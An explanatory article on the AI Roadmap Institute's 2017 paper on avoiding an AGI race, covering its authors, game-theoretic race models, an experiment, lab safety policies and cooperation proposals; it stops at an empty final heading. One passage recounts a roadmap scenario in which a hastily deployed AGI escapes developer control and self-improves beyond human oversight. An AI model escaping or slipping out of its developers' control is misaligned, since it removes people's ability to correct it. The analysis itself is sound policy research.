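# "Avoiding the Precipice": the AI Roadmap Institute's 2017 paper on preventing a race to artificial general intelligence

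## What is "Avoiding the Precipice", and who wrote it?

*Avoiding the Precipice* (2017), by Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues, is a short online paper about competition among developers of artificial general intelligence (AGI). An AGI is an AI system that can do a broad range of intellectual tasks at least as well as humans. The paper's subtitle is "Race Avoidance in the Development of Artificial General Intelligence". It summarises a one-day workshop that the AI Roadmap Institute held in Prague in May 2017, at the office of GoodAI, the company that founded the institute.

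The authors ask how AGI research can avoid becoming a race in which researchers and companies neglect safety to deploy a powerful but unsafe system sooner. They call the problem "largely unsolved" and their own contribution "step 0": a statement of the problem, a list of possible participants in a race, two diagrams of how events could go, and some suggestions for cooperation. They also announce a prize competition that would put the same question to the public.

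### The basic terms

People at GoodAI often wrote "general AI" where others write AGI, and "Avoiding the Precipice" uses both terms. In *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence*, Rosa and Feyereisl (2016) contrasted general AI with narrow AI, which usually solves one specific problem and cannot transfer its skills to another domain. They used "human-level" to mean, roughly, a machine that can do as many tasks as most people, at least as accurately. They conceded that the term was vague and that the line between narrow and general was "somewhat contrived". Nobody had built such a machine. Quartz, reporting on GoodAI in February 2017, wrote that AGI existed for the time being in the minds of science fiction writers.

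AI safety is the work of keeping AI systems from causing harm, whether by accident or through misuse. "Avoiding the Precipice" doesn't define the term, but it gives two examples: interpretability (understanding how a system reaches its outputs) and avoiding bias. Its authors chose these because both were practical problems for the AI of 2017 as well as for a future AGI.

An AI race is a competition to be first to build or deploy very powerful AI. Race dynamics are the way each competitor's choices about speed and caution push the others to change theirs. For example, if one laboratory cuts its testing short, a rival that planned to test for longer has a reason not to. Rosa (2017), in *Results and Evaluation for Gradual Learning Round of the General AI Challenge*, warned that developers might neglect safety procedures, or their agreements with others, to gain a first-mover advantage. A central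 assumption of *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is likewise that hurrying leaves less room for cautious development and less time for society to adapt.

First-mover advantage is the lasting benefit of building a technology first. In many industries it is modest, because imitators catch up. Afanasjeva and colleagues thought it would be decisive for AGI, because they expected the first system's abilities to grow exponentially and leave everyone else behind. That would make AGI development a winner-takes-all race, in which the first to finish gets nearly all the benefit. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership imagined a single actor with a monopoly on AGI and a lead of years in their report on a second workshop, held in Tokyo that October.

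"Avoiding the Precipice" is a little inconsistent about how much the winner of the race would gain. The summary mentions an "apparent" winner-takes-all race, which leaves open whether the winner would in fact take everything. The body states without qualification that first-mover advantage "will be decisive", and offers only the expected exponential growth as support.

### GoodAI, the institute and the Challenge

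GoodAI is a company in Prague that set out to build AGI. Its founder, Marek Rosa, made his money in video games. His studio, Keen Software House, produced *Space Engineers*, which had sold more than two million copies by 2017. GoodAI began as a project inside the studio in January 2014, according to Rosa's *GoodAI One Year Later* (2016), and was announced publicly in July 2015. Rosa put in $10 million at the start. By 2017 the company had about twenty researchers. On its *Team, partners and supporters* page, GoodAI describes its mission as developing general AI "as fast as possible" to help humanity and understand the universe.

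In the same August 2016 post, Rosa suggested an independent institute that would collect and compare roadmaps. Some roadmaps were research plans that listed, in order, the skills an AI would have to acquire to reach human level. Others dealt with safety and the longer-term future. These are closer to the roadmaps in *Avoiding the Precipice*, which are diagrams of possible futures that show states of affairs and the decisions or events that lead from one to the next.

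The company presented the AI Roadmap Institute in December 2016 at a workshop of NIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in Barcelona. This may not have been the first presentation, since Rosa also gave a talk on the institute at that year's Robophilosophy conference. The paper for Barcelona, Rosa and Feyereisl's *Consolidating the Search for General AI*, is almost entirely about research plans and does not mention safety. It includes a comparison of two software environments for training AI agents, as a sample of what the institute would do "on a daily basis". The Prague workshop, less than six months later, was therefore a shift towards the other kind of roadmap.

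The institute's independence is doubtful. Afanasjeva and colleagues call it "independent" in the same sentence where they say GoodAI founded it. On the institute's undated team page, GoodAI lists seven people, including Rosa as founder and Jan Feyereisl as executive director. All seven held posts at GoodAI or advised it. GoodAI lists five outside academics and entrepreneurs separately as collaborators and advisors.

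The General AI Challenge was the company's other public project, a series of prize competitions with a $5 million fund spread over several years. It opened on 15 February 2017 with a technical round worth $50,000 (Rosa, 2017, *First round of General AI Challenge just launched*). Entrants had to build an agent capable of "gradual learning", which means using existing skills to learn new ones more efficiently. More than 500 people from 56 countries registered, and they submitted 13 entries. No agent completed all the test tasks, so the jury named no winner and divided $7,000 among four finalists. The second round was to be about race avoidance, and the Prague workshop was the first step in preparing it.

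### The six authors

The paper has six authors: Olga Afanasjeva, Jan Feyereisl, Marek Havrda, Martin Holec, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Martin Poliak. They are also the only workshop participants it names. Afanasjeva, Havrda and Poliak are listed under GoodAI, and Feyereisl under both GoodAI and the institute. The two outsiders were Holec, from the information studies department of Masaryk University in Brno, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge.

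In February 2017, Afanasjeva, whose name comes first on the paper, was both chief operating officer (COO) of GoodAI and Director of the General AI Challenge, the competition that the paper announces. Both roles are given in an interview by RE-WORK, an events company, and the institute's team page also lists the COO title.

The names are in alphabetical order, so "Afanasjeva et al." is no evidence that Afanasjeva led the work. The text does not show who contributed what. The only sign of a division of labour is that GoodAI made the second of the two diagrams before the workshop, so at least part of the content did not originate in the discussion among the six. GoodAI's own people did not always cite the paper by its authors' names. The Tokyo report's references list the AI Roadmap Institute as the author.

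Rosa is not on the byline of "Avoiding the Precipice". Rosa (2017), in *AI Race Avoidance*, announced the paper on his blog as the institute's work. By contrast, Rosa (2017), in *Report from the AI Race Avoidance Workshop, Tokyo*, said he had "coauthored" the Tokyo report. He founded the company and the institute and may well have shaped the thinking of both, but nothing in these documents shows that he helped write "Avoiding the Precipice".

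### When the workshop took place and when the paper appeared

The authors date the workshop to 29 May 2017. GoodAI, in its list of the institute's events, has it under 28 May. The later date is the better one. The same list puts the institute's founding at NIPS under 8 December 2016, while MAIN@NIPS's *Machine Intelligence Workshop @ NIPS 2016* page, which comes from the organisers of that event, has Friday 9 December. The list therefore seems to run a day early, at least in places. (28 May 2017 was also a Sunday, which proves little about a workshop of six people.)

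The paper's exact publication date is unclear, but it is older than 2 November 2017, the date given for the full text on GoodAI's site. A teaser on the company's blog, GoodAI's *AVOIDING THE PRECIPICE* (2017), is dated 6 September and consists of the paper's opening lines with a link to the rest.

Rosa's announcement supports the same conclusion. One copy is dated 2 November, but in it Rosa looks forward to an October workshop in Tokyo, which took place on 13 October, so Rosa must have written it before then. Another copy has a web address from September. The November dates probably show when older posts were moved to new pages.

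"Avoiding the Precipice" most likely first appeared on Medium, the blogging platform, between the end of May and 6 September 2017. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), a later paper on how to tell when AGI is within reach of a crash programme, lists it as published on Medium that year.

### Developers warning about a race among developers

Four of the six authors worked for or advised a company that was trying to build AGI as fast as it could. "Avoiding the Precipice" warns about what happens when companies do this. It lists the authors' affiliations but doesn't discuss the tension between those affiliations and its argument.

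The institute also wanted to speed up the search for general AI. Its mission was to "accelerate the search for safe human-level artificial intelligence", but it didn't always include the word "safe", which weakens the case for reading the mission as mainly about safety. In April 2017 it ran a workshop called "Accelerating the Search for General Artificial Intelligence". Its events list for May includes a talk in Berlin called "How to get to general AI fast?", less than three weeks before the Prague meeting on how to avoid a race. In a talk on GoodAI and the road to general AI, Feyereisl introduced the institute and the Challenge as initiatives that would "speed up the search". Poliak was also working to build general AI. When a programmer complained under Rosa's launch post that the Challenge's training tasks were too hard, Poliak explained in detail how the team had designed and tested them.

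The authors and their employer also wanted things from the discussion that reflect a developer's interests. The authors hoped that openness about the race might reduce "regulation over-shooting" and political control that could hinder AI research. One of the questions in Rosa's announcement was how to stop the first developers of AGI from becoming a target. That is a fair question, but people who hope to be among those developers are the most likely to raise it.

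The warning could still be right, and the authors' position can be seen more kindly. If the danger is a race among developers, then developers have to change their conduct, and they may be more willing to listen to other developers than to outsiders. The authors wrote "as a community of AI developers". GoodAI was also working on safety before the paper. In August 2016 one of its four working groups was an AI safety team, whose tasks included creating an alliance of researchers committed to safe development. A year later, GoodAI reported on its blog that it had signed an open letter urging the United Nations to ban lethal autonomous weapons. Ó hÉigeartaigh came from a centre that studies catastrophic risks and was not trying to build AGI.

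GoodAI's leaders came to accept, however, that good intentions do not take a company out of a race. In the Tokyo report, Rosa and colleagues wrote that race dynamics may develop whatever the actors' motives are. Their first example was an actor who wants to develop powerful AI "as fast as possible to help humanity", which is very nearly GoodAI's own mission statement. Afanasjeva still held that ambition in March 2018, describing general AI in the slides for a talk, *Solving the AI Race*, as "the ultimate leverage" against humanity's worst problems. In the Prague paper, the authors had promised more workshops, more roadmaps and the prize round, but had set no condition on how fast GoodAI itself would work.

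## Does competition lead AI developers to neglect safety?

Afanasjeva and colleagues argue in one short paragraph that it could. Their argument has five steps:

1. The capabilities of the first AGI will grow exponentially.
2. Other developers will therefore struggle to catch up.
3. So first-mover advantage will decide who wins the race.
4. Once the race is on, developers may stop treating slow, tedious safety work as a priority.
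5. The risk of an AI-related disaster then rises.

The authors assert step 1 and infer steps 2 and 3 from it. They give no reason for step 4, which they hedge with "There is a chance". Only step 5 has a citation, to *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's mathematical model of an AI race.

The citation is attached to step 5, which Armstrong and colleagues "simply assume", along with the first AI being very powerful. They derive step 4, which the 2017 paper left unsupported, so their model helps the argument one step earlier than the citation suggests. At least one person at the Prague workshop knew the model well, since Armstrong and colleagues thank Ó hÉigeartaigh for helpful discussions.

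### Why careful teams would cut corners

In the model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, which is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and only that team's safety level affects the outcome. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

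Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the rival, so a team with e = 0 doesn't care who builds the AI, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own.

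Suppose that there are two teams, that µ is 1 and enmity is 0.8, and that neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. Both start at total safety, and each has an even chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth 0.8 more to it than losing to a safe rival, so it gains 0.008. But it also adds a 0.01 risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, a loss of 0.005. Both teams therefore cut safety. As they keep cutting, winning becomes worth less because the winner's AI is more likely to fail. They stop when safety reaches 0.625, where the gain and the loss from a further cut of 0.01 are both 0.005. The chance of disaster is then 37.5%, whereas a team with no rival would have chosen total safety.

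The general formula for this case is s = µ/(en), with safety capped at 1. A third team would lower safety in the example to about 0.42 and raise the chance of disaster to 58%. With two teams, reducing enmity to 0.5 would raise safety to 1. A higher µ also increases safety, because skill then counts for more in the race and corner-cutting for less.

Extra teams don't always make things worse. If each team knows its own capability but nobody else's, and capability matters a lot, Armstrong and colleagues find that extra teams lower the risk. Only weak teams gamble in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field. (They also find that more information can raise the risk, which complicates any call for openness.)

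The model shows that step 4 can happen even when every team wants to avoid a disaster. It can't show how likely this is, since µ and e are free parameters that nobody has measured for real developers. It also assumes that speed and safety conflict, because every unit of safety is subtracted from a team's score. Some safety work probably slows developers down, but work that helps them understand a system better may also make it easier to improve or sell. To that extent, the pressure to neglect safety is weaker than in the model.

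### When speed is worth the risk

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines when cutting corners is bad for developers as a group. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which simulated developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. Safe developers pay for precautions and move at a speed of 1. Unsafe developers move s times as fast (here s means speed, not safety), but with probability p they suffer a setback and lose their gains. The first to finish takes a large prize, and developers who finish together share it.

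In the model, when a race is short and the prize is much larger than any income along the way, safe development is better for the group if p > 1 − 1/s, but imitation favours it only if p > 1 − 1/(3s).

The thresholds for s = 1.5 follow from the developers' expected payoffs, where half the prize, earned at normal speed, counts as 1. Two safe developers get 1 each. Two unsafe developers also share the prize, but they finish 1.5 times as fast, so each can expect 1.5(1 − p). That is less than 1 when p is above 0.33, so both would then do better if both were safe. However, an unsafe developer who meets a safe one takes the whole prize and can expect 3(1 − p), while the safe one gets nothing. If half of all rivals are safe and half unsafe, being unsafe has the higher expected payoff until p reaches 0.78.

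When the risk is between 0.33 and 0.78, unsafe development spreads against the common interest, as Afanasjeva and colleagues feared. Above 0.78, the danger is so great that safe development spreads without any rules. Below 0.33, all the developers do better by being fast, and Han and colleagues warn that regulation there could do harm. "Avoiding the Precipice" doesn't consider this possibility and treats neglect of safety as a mistake however small the risk.

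If an AGI disaster could kill people who had no stake in the prize, the tolerable risk would be far below 30%. In the basic model, an unsafe developer that suffers a setback loses only its own winnings. Han and colleagues report that the results hold when the other competitors share the damage, but they measure social welfare as the average payoff of the developers, which leaves out harm to anyone else.

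The length of the race also matters. With a setback risk of 60%, unsafe developers dominated short races, but safe ones took over in long races, where steady income along the way mattered more than the final prize. Step 4 is therefore most plausible when developers think the finish is near.

### Does it matter how many competitors there are?

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more of them into speed, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic when it arrives. Above a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda's explanation, in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, is that a catastrophe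 would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

The same critical number of firms determines whether extra resources make AGI safer. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They also make it safer when there are few firms, because firms spend some of the extra on safety, but more dangerous when there are many. At the start of the 2017 paper, Afanasjeva and colleagues mention "astronomical" investment as a sign of rising stakes, but by this result more investment per firm increases the danger only when there are many firms. Limits on computing power, which many people propose as a safety measure, could therefore reduce safety in an industry with only a few firms.

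A year earlier, one of the three economists had reached a different conclusion about the effect of adding competitors. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) found that recklessness is greatest with two developers and falls as more join. In its model, each developer decides how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the product stronger, but the least careful developer sets the risk of catastrophe for everyone. A more careful developer loses ground without reducing that risk, so all of them end up equally reckless. With more rivals, a small loosening is less likely to change who wins. The benefit of loosening is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of developers, which gives 0.25 for two developers, 0.19 for four and 0.09 for ten.

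Developers compete over the date of arrival in the 2026 model and over the strength of the finished product in the 2025 model. Both models support the basic claim that rivalry makes developers less careful than they would be alone. They don't settle whether ten laboratories are more dangerous than three, and Polborn's result for larger numbers of developers depends on them caring much more about survival than about winning.

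Economists also disagree about whether fear of a shared catastrophe can stop a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that it can't, because a catastrophe is equally bad for a developer whether the developer or its rival causes it. When the developer compares deploying now with letting the rival go first, the danger cancels out, however large the catastrophe would be.

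*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by Fudenberg and Koh, is more hopeful. In its model, two firms can change their speed at any time while safety research advances steadily in the background. Firms that are level with each other may both pause if they have not gone too far beyond what is safe, which gives safety research time to catch up. If they have gone too far, they race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes the result that a permanent race is possible when risk is low but not when it is high. The disagreement is over whether one developer's restraint changes anything, which depends on whether its rival would stop too or deploy regardless.

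### An experiment with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a game similar to the one Han had modelled. They recruited 338 people online and paired them, with each person playing a company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The game ran for at least five rounds, with a one-in-five chance of ending after each round from then on, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

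The player who had gone furthest won a prize of 100 units, but could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Before the experiment, the researchers registered two hypotheses: that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, and that their general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, would predict unsafe choices. The results supported neither. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. (The 10% group was added later and was not part of the preregistered test.) This also fits poorly with the theory. By the researchers' calculations, aggressive strategies make sense in this game at 60%, but at 90% the best response is to start safe and then copy the rival.

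They then explored the data for other patterns. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. For a player who was level with the rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival's last choice had been Unsafe.

The evidence for the finding in the title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the player who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left each player's first-round choice out of the analysis (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

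The experiment can't show that competition causes unsafe choices, because every player had a rival and no group played alone for comparison. Some people playing alone would probably have chosen Unsafe too, since it paid more in every round whatever the other player did. The rules also gave players who were behind an extra reason to take risks, because only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, and someone who expected to lose had little to fear. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas the disaster that Afanasjeva and colleagues had in mind would hurt everyone. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge most of these limits and describe their main results as associations, not causes.

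### Is being first decisive?

Exponential growth doesn't make a lead permanent by itself. Suppose two systems double in capability every six months and one started six months earlier. The leader will always be twice as capable but only six months ahead. For the others to have no chance of catching up, the leader must grow faster because it is in the lead, for example by using its AI to do AI research. Afanasjeva and colleagues don't argue that a lead speeds up growth in this way.

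In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute a stronger version of step 3, in which the first to control AGI can dominate everyone else. They point out that progress may come in many small steps, none large enough to give a developer power over a rival one step behind. An AI at level 30 might give its owner control over someone with an AI at level 15, but perhaps nobody will ever get that far ahead. The leader may find further progress harder while followers find it easier to catch up, partly by training their systems on the leader's outputs.

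States could also steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, where only level 5 protects against the best-resourced states. A state that feared losing might also sabotage or even bomb the leader's data centres. The possibility of theft or sabotage weakens the first-mover advantage, but it makes a race more dangerous in other ways.

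The two authors accept that AI might speed up AI research enough to create a large gap, but leave the question open. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, have modelled when economic feedback turns one economy's temporary lead over another into a lasting one. They warn against both overreacting to temporary leads and underestimating the conditions in which a lead lasts.

The 2017 claim that first-mover advantage "will be decisive" is therefore too strong, but the rest of the argument can hold without it. A developer's temptation to cut corners depends on what it expects to gain by winning. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 forecast reportedly influenced policymakers in Washington, as writing that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". A developer who believes this has a motive to neglect safety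 even if it's false.

### Company policies that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, both have safety policies that let their safeguards depend partly on what competitors do. This shows that both companies take the pressure in step 4 seriously enough to plan for it, though it doesn't prove that either has neglected safety because of a rival.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to have safeguards in place before it deploys a model with "High" capabilities in areas such as biological weapons, and to halt development of a model with "Critical" capabilities until it has worked out what safeguards would be enough. But when OpenAI announced this version, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed,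 publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep safeguards at a "more protective" level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

Anthropic made a larger change to its policy in February 2026. The earlier version committed the company to keeping the risks from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, noted that the company had dropped its commitment to pause but had not lowered any existing safeguards.

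The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force from July makes an argument close to the 2017 paper's. If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen. If Anthropic ever justifies going ahead mainly by pointing to the risks that other developers pose anyway, its board and a separate oversight trust must both approve the risk report. Anthropic (2026) also says it remains free to pause when the policy doesn't require it.

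Some commitments that depend on what rivals do favour safety. GovAI reports that Anthropic promised to match competitors' safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same. Anthropic has also promised to delay development for as long as necessary to contain catastrophic risk if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model. That promise lapses when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

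The models give mixed support for policies like these. Han and colleagues included developers who start safe and then copy their rival, but in short races these developers did not change either threshold. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that convincingly commits to slower, safer development leads its rivals to slow down too. But a company's promise is less convincing if the company may relax it when a rival behaves badly.

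## Who did the authors think was in the race, and what could make them cooperate?

Afanasjeva and colleagues in Prague had many kinds of actor in mind besides companies. They listed the possible participants in a table, along with the actions and conditions that might shape a race, and called the list extensive but not exhaustive. GoodAI's copy of the paper has only a link marked "original document" in place of the table.

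A public spreadsheet is probably the same table, but this is an inference from its contents. Its headings mostly fit the authors' description. However, its cells don't mention the paper or the workshop, and it has no heading for the "states" of the race that the description also promises. It has 58 entries under five headings:

| Heading | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | 18 | companies, national governments, rogue actors, private investors, religious groups |
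| Actor motivators | 11 | altruism, economic dominance, revenge, ego |
| Actions | 11 | espionage, hype, technical barriers, global disasters |
| Interventions on processes | 13 | theft, nationalization, ethical restrictions, going undercover |
| AI race drivers and disruptors | 5 | information sharing, surveillance, single partnership |

The most unusual entries concern life inside a laboratory. The table lists team leaders and team members as separate actors, and its motives include team rivalry and mistrust inside teams. Rosa wrote in his announcement of the paper that the same problems recur at every scale, so individuals, teams, companies and governments all need reliable ways to cooperate. The table also describes individual talent as a "finite pool of researchers". If skilled researchers are scarce, they have some power over the race, because a company can't easily replace people who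 refuse to work on a rushed system.

The categories overlap. Nationalization appears as both an intervention and a race driver or disruptor, and regulation is both an action and an intervention. Some of the "actions", such as technical barriers and international tensions, are conditions that no single actor chooses. The last heading mixes things that speed up a race with things that slow it down, and information sharing could do either.

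A bigger weakness is that the table doesn't show what each actor could do to influence the race. Readers can work out for themselves that investors could withdraw money and that governments could regulate or nationalize a company. It is harder to work out who could slow down whom, and what they would lose by doing so, and the table doesn't help with that. Chip makers and data centre owners, who could restrict the supply of computing power, have no entry of their own.

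### Two ways to draw a race

The authors tried two ways to turn this material into roadmaps. The first is a timeline, read from top to bottom. Each state of affairs is placed on the line, surrounded by the actors, actions and risk factors that influence it most. Their example covers the period before anyone has built an AGI.

The second method is a decision tree. Each node is a situation, and each link is a decision by a company, a government, a rogue actor or another main player. The example starts when an imaginary company, C1, becomes the first to develop an AGI. Traffic-light colours show whether an outcome is good, bad or in between.

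The authors wanted to concentrate on the time before AGI, because they thought avoiding a race should be "a preventative, rather than a curative effort". Neither diagram is well suited to this. The timeline covers the right period but can't compare the results of different decisions, because it has no branches. The tree has branches, but it starts when C1 has already won the race.

GoodAI's *Roadmapping the AI race to help ensure safe development of AGI* (2018) explains a later roadmap of the same kind, again with C1 at its centre. In the first of the roadmap's three scenarios, C1 creates an AGI while its rivals are still trying to. C1 becomes anxious, deploys the system before making sure it is safe, and loses control of it.

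What happens next depends on how fast the AGI improves itself. If it improves too fast for its developers to catch up, humans no longer control the future. The result may be doomsday or a kind of coexistence in which some people merge with the AGI and others get none of its benefits. If it improves more slowly, it may disrupt the economy enough that the affected groups form a safety consortium that includes C1. The consortium brings the AGI under control and can then recreate a safe version openly.

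This recovery is possible only if the AGI's self-improvement is "not exponential". But Afanasjeva and colleagues had predicted exponential growth and based their case for a decisive first-mover advantage on it. C1 can therefore recover from its mistake only if their prediction was wrong, in which case C1 had less reason to hurry.

In the second scenario, developers keep most of their research private but work hard on safety. A few of them begin to cooperate on low-stakes safety problems, and their group may grow into "United AI", a global body named by analogy with the United Nations, whose members would work together on algorithms and safety. GoodAI considered this the likelier route to a safe AGI because all the available talent could help with safety features and testing. If the developers trust each other too little, they work in secret instead. Then C1 may end up with a monopoly, or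 several AGIs may appear at about the same time and lead either to a "war of AGIs" or to a stable balance like the one after the Second World War. (In one branch, C1 quietly leaves Earth to explore the universe.)

The third scenario is a gradual transition from narrow AI, in which companies first learn to trust each other by cooperating on the safety of narrow systems. GoodAI noted that a developer working only on AGI might be left out of this arrangement.

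GoodAI concluded that collaboration was one of the keys to avoiding disaster. The roadmap can't be evidence for this, because GoodAI chose the branches and their outcomes and gave no probabilities. The roadmap is more useful for showing where the difficulty lies. United AI and the secret projects grow out of the same situation, depending on whether the developers trust each other. GoodAI admitted that finding the right incentives to cooperate at each point "remains one of the biggest challenges".

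### Cooperation between people who disagree about dates

Developers may also disagree about how much time they have. Afanasjeva and colleagues suggested planning with probabilities, and asked what roadmap one would draw given a 25% chance of AGI within 15 years and a 75% chance of it in 15 to 400 years. Although AGI is more likely to arrive in the later period, the annual probability is higher in the first 15 years. If the chances are spread evenly within each period, it is about 1.7% a year at first and only about 0.2% a year after that. A roadmap for only the later period would therefore leave out the years that need attention soonest.

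The authors also worried about false alarms, which they compared to the boy who cried wolf. If people keep announcing that AGI is close and it doesn't arrive, developers, safety researchers and investors may stop trusting each other. They may also stop believing that AGI could come soon, and so underestimate the danger of a rogue actor deploying unsafe AGI.

They proposed starting with problems that matter regardless of when AGI arrives. A company that expects AGI in ten years and one that expects it in two hundred both sell systems today and benefit from understanding how those systems reach their outputs. They can work on this together without first agreeing on a forecast. This is a sensible way to start cooperation, but it is less effective at sustaining it. The company that expects AGI in ten years has a much stronger motive to stop cooperating when AGI seems close, which is also when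 unsafe development was most advantageous in Han and colleagues' model.

### What did the authors propose?

Afanasjeva and colleagues suggested four main forms of cooperation:

- **Low-stakes cooperation first.** Actors would begin with things that cost them little competitively, such as developing talent together or linking safety researchers with industry. This would build trust in small steps, and the authors hoped that what people learned would travel up "all the way to regulatory levels". They expected working prototypes to achieve more than purely theoretical arguments.
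- **Open safety research.** Researchers would do their safety work openly, so that anyone could use the results.
- **An "AI safety helpline".** Anyone could get help and use the shared knowledge for free, without revealing who they were or what they were building.
- **Alliances that grow gradually.** Alliances would be open to newcomers, who would start with low-stakes issues and take on more as trust grew.

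The helpline is the most original of these. A secretive developer may avoid asking for advice because its questions would show rivals what it is working on, and anonymity removes that risk. The helpline is also the only one of the four proposals that offers direct help to developers who would never join an alliance. The authors wanted an incentive that would influence "even unknown actors", and an anonymous service at least makes safety easier for them. But an adviser who doesn't know what the caller is building can give only general advice, and can't find out whether the caller followed it.

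Gradual alliances have a different problem, because even years of good partnership on low-stakes matters are weak evidence of what a company would do when a large lead was at stake.

All four proposals are voluntary, which fits the authors' view of regulation. They wanted policy makers to take part in the discussion, and they expected cooperation among developers to inform regulators. But they proposed no rule for developers, and mentioned excessive regulation only to say that openness might help prevent it. Their worry has some support in Han and colleagues' finding that regulation can do harm when the risk is low. That finding doesn't help with a developer who ignores a voluntary arrangement when the risk is high.

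The paper contains no method of verification, no penalty for breaking an agreement, and no plan for actors who refuse to cooperate, even though its summary warns that a race could tempt key players to "defy established agreements". The spreadsheet has entries for surveillance, monitoring the progress of groups, and "regulation and enforcement", but the authors didn't develop any of them into a proposal.

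Rosa saw these gaps and asked how to get the winner of a race to honour its original agreements, and how to guarantee a safe future if there are "unknown non-cooperators". He also asked how much transparency was best and how to demonstrate it. He left these questions to the October workshop and the prize round.

### Can openness make a race more dangerous?

The authors called transparency an "essential part" of solving the world's worst problems, including the AI race. They also warned that some intuitive forms of cooperation might reduce safety. They cited a model by Armstrong and colleagues in which this can happen when teams learn each other's capabilities.

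In the earlier example, two teams with an enmity of 0.8 both chose a safety level of 0.625 when neither knew any capabilities, which gave a 37.5% chance of disaster. Suppose instead that both know one team is ahead by 0.1. If the leader keeps its safety at 0.625, its rival can overtake it by choosing a level just below 0.525. The rival will do so, because winning at that level is worth about 0.525 to it and losing is worth only 0.125. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its own safety to 0.125 or less, where the rival no longer gains by overtaking. The chance of disaster is then at least 87.5%. But if the lead is 0.8 or more, the leader can choose total safety and still win.

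Information therefore helps when the teams are far apart and does harm when they are close. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, asked which effect is stronger. They kept the basic structure of the model, now with two states as the competitors, but dropped the assumption that the better performer always wins. Instead, they calculated state i's chance of beating state j as

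P(i wins) = e^(mkᵢ) / (e^(mkᵢ) + e^(mkⱼ))

where k is a state's performance after subtracting what it spends on safety, and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. If m is 1, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52% chance of winning. If m is 10, the chance is 73%, and if m is 100 the lead is almost certain to win. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the extreme case in which m is infinite.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a race is less risky when states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, unless the race is highly decisive. In a less decisive race, luck matters more and cutting corners gives a smaller advantage, so even fairly close rivals have less reason to do it. The researchers expect high decisiveness when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, so publishing capabilities could still be dangerous if AGI comes mostly from scaling up known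 methods.

The race to build the nuclear bomb illustrates the benefit of information about a rival's progress. The researchers argue that the United States favoured speed over safety partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

These results are about knowledge of capabilities, while the 2017 proposals are mostly about safety methods. A lab can publish a technique for finding hidden flaws in a model without revealing how good its best model is, and a caller to the helpline would reveal nothing. The danger Armstrong and colleagues identified therefore applies more to the 2017 paper's general praise of transparency than to its specific suggestions.

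In practice, the two kinds of information are hard to separate. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to define which work improves AI capabilities, so that companies or governments could limit the computing power spent on it. They wanted to exempt some safety work but concluded that the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect classification. They preferred a definition that counts some harmless activities as capability research to one that misses real capability research, because companies would have a motive to relabel their work.

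### The proposals of late 2026

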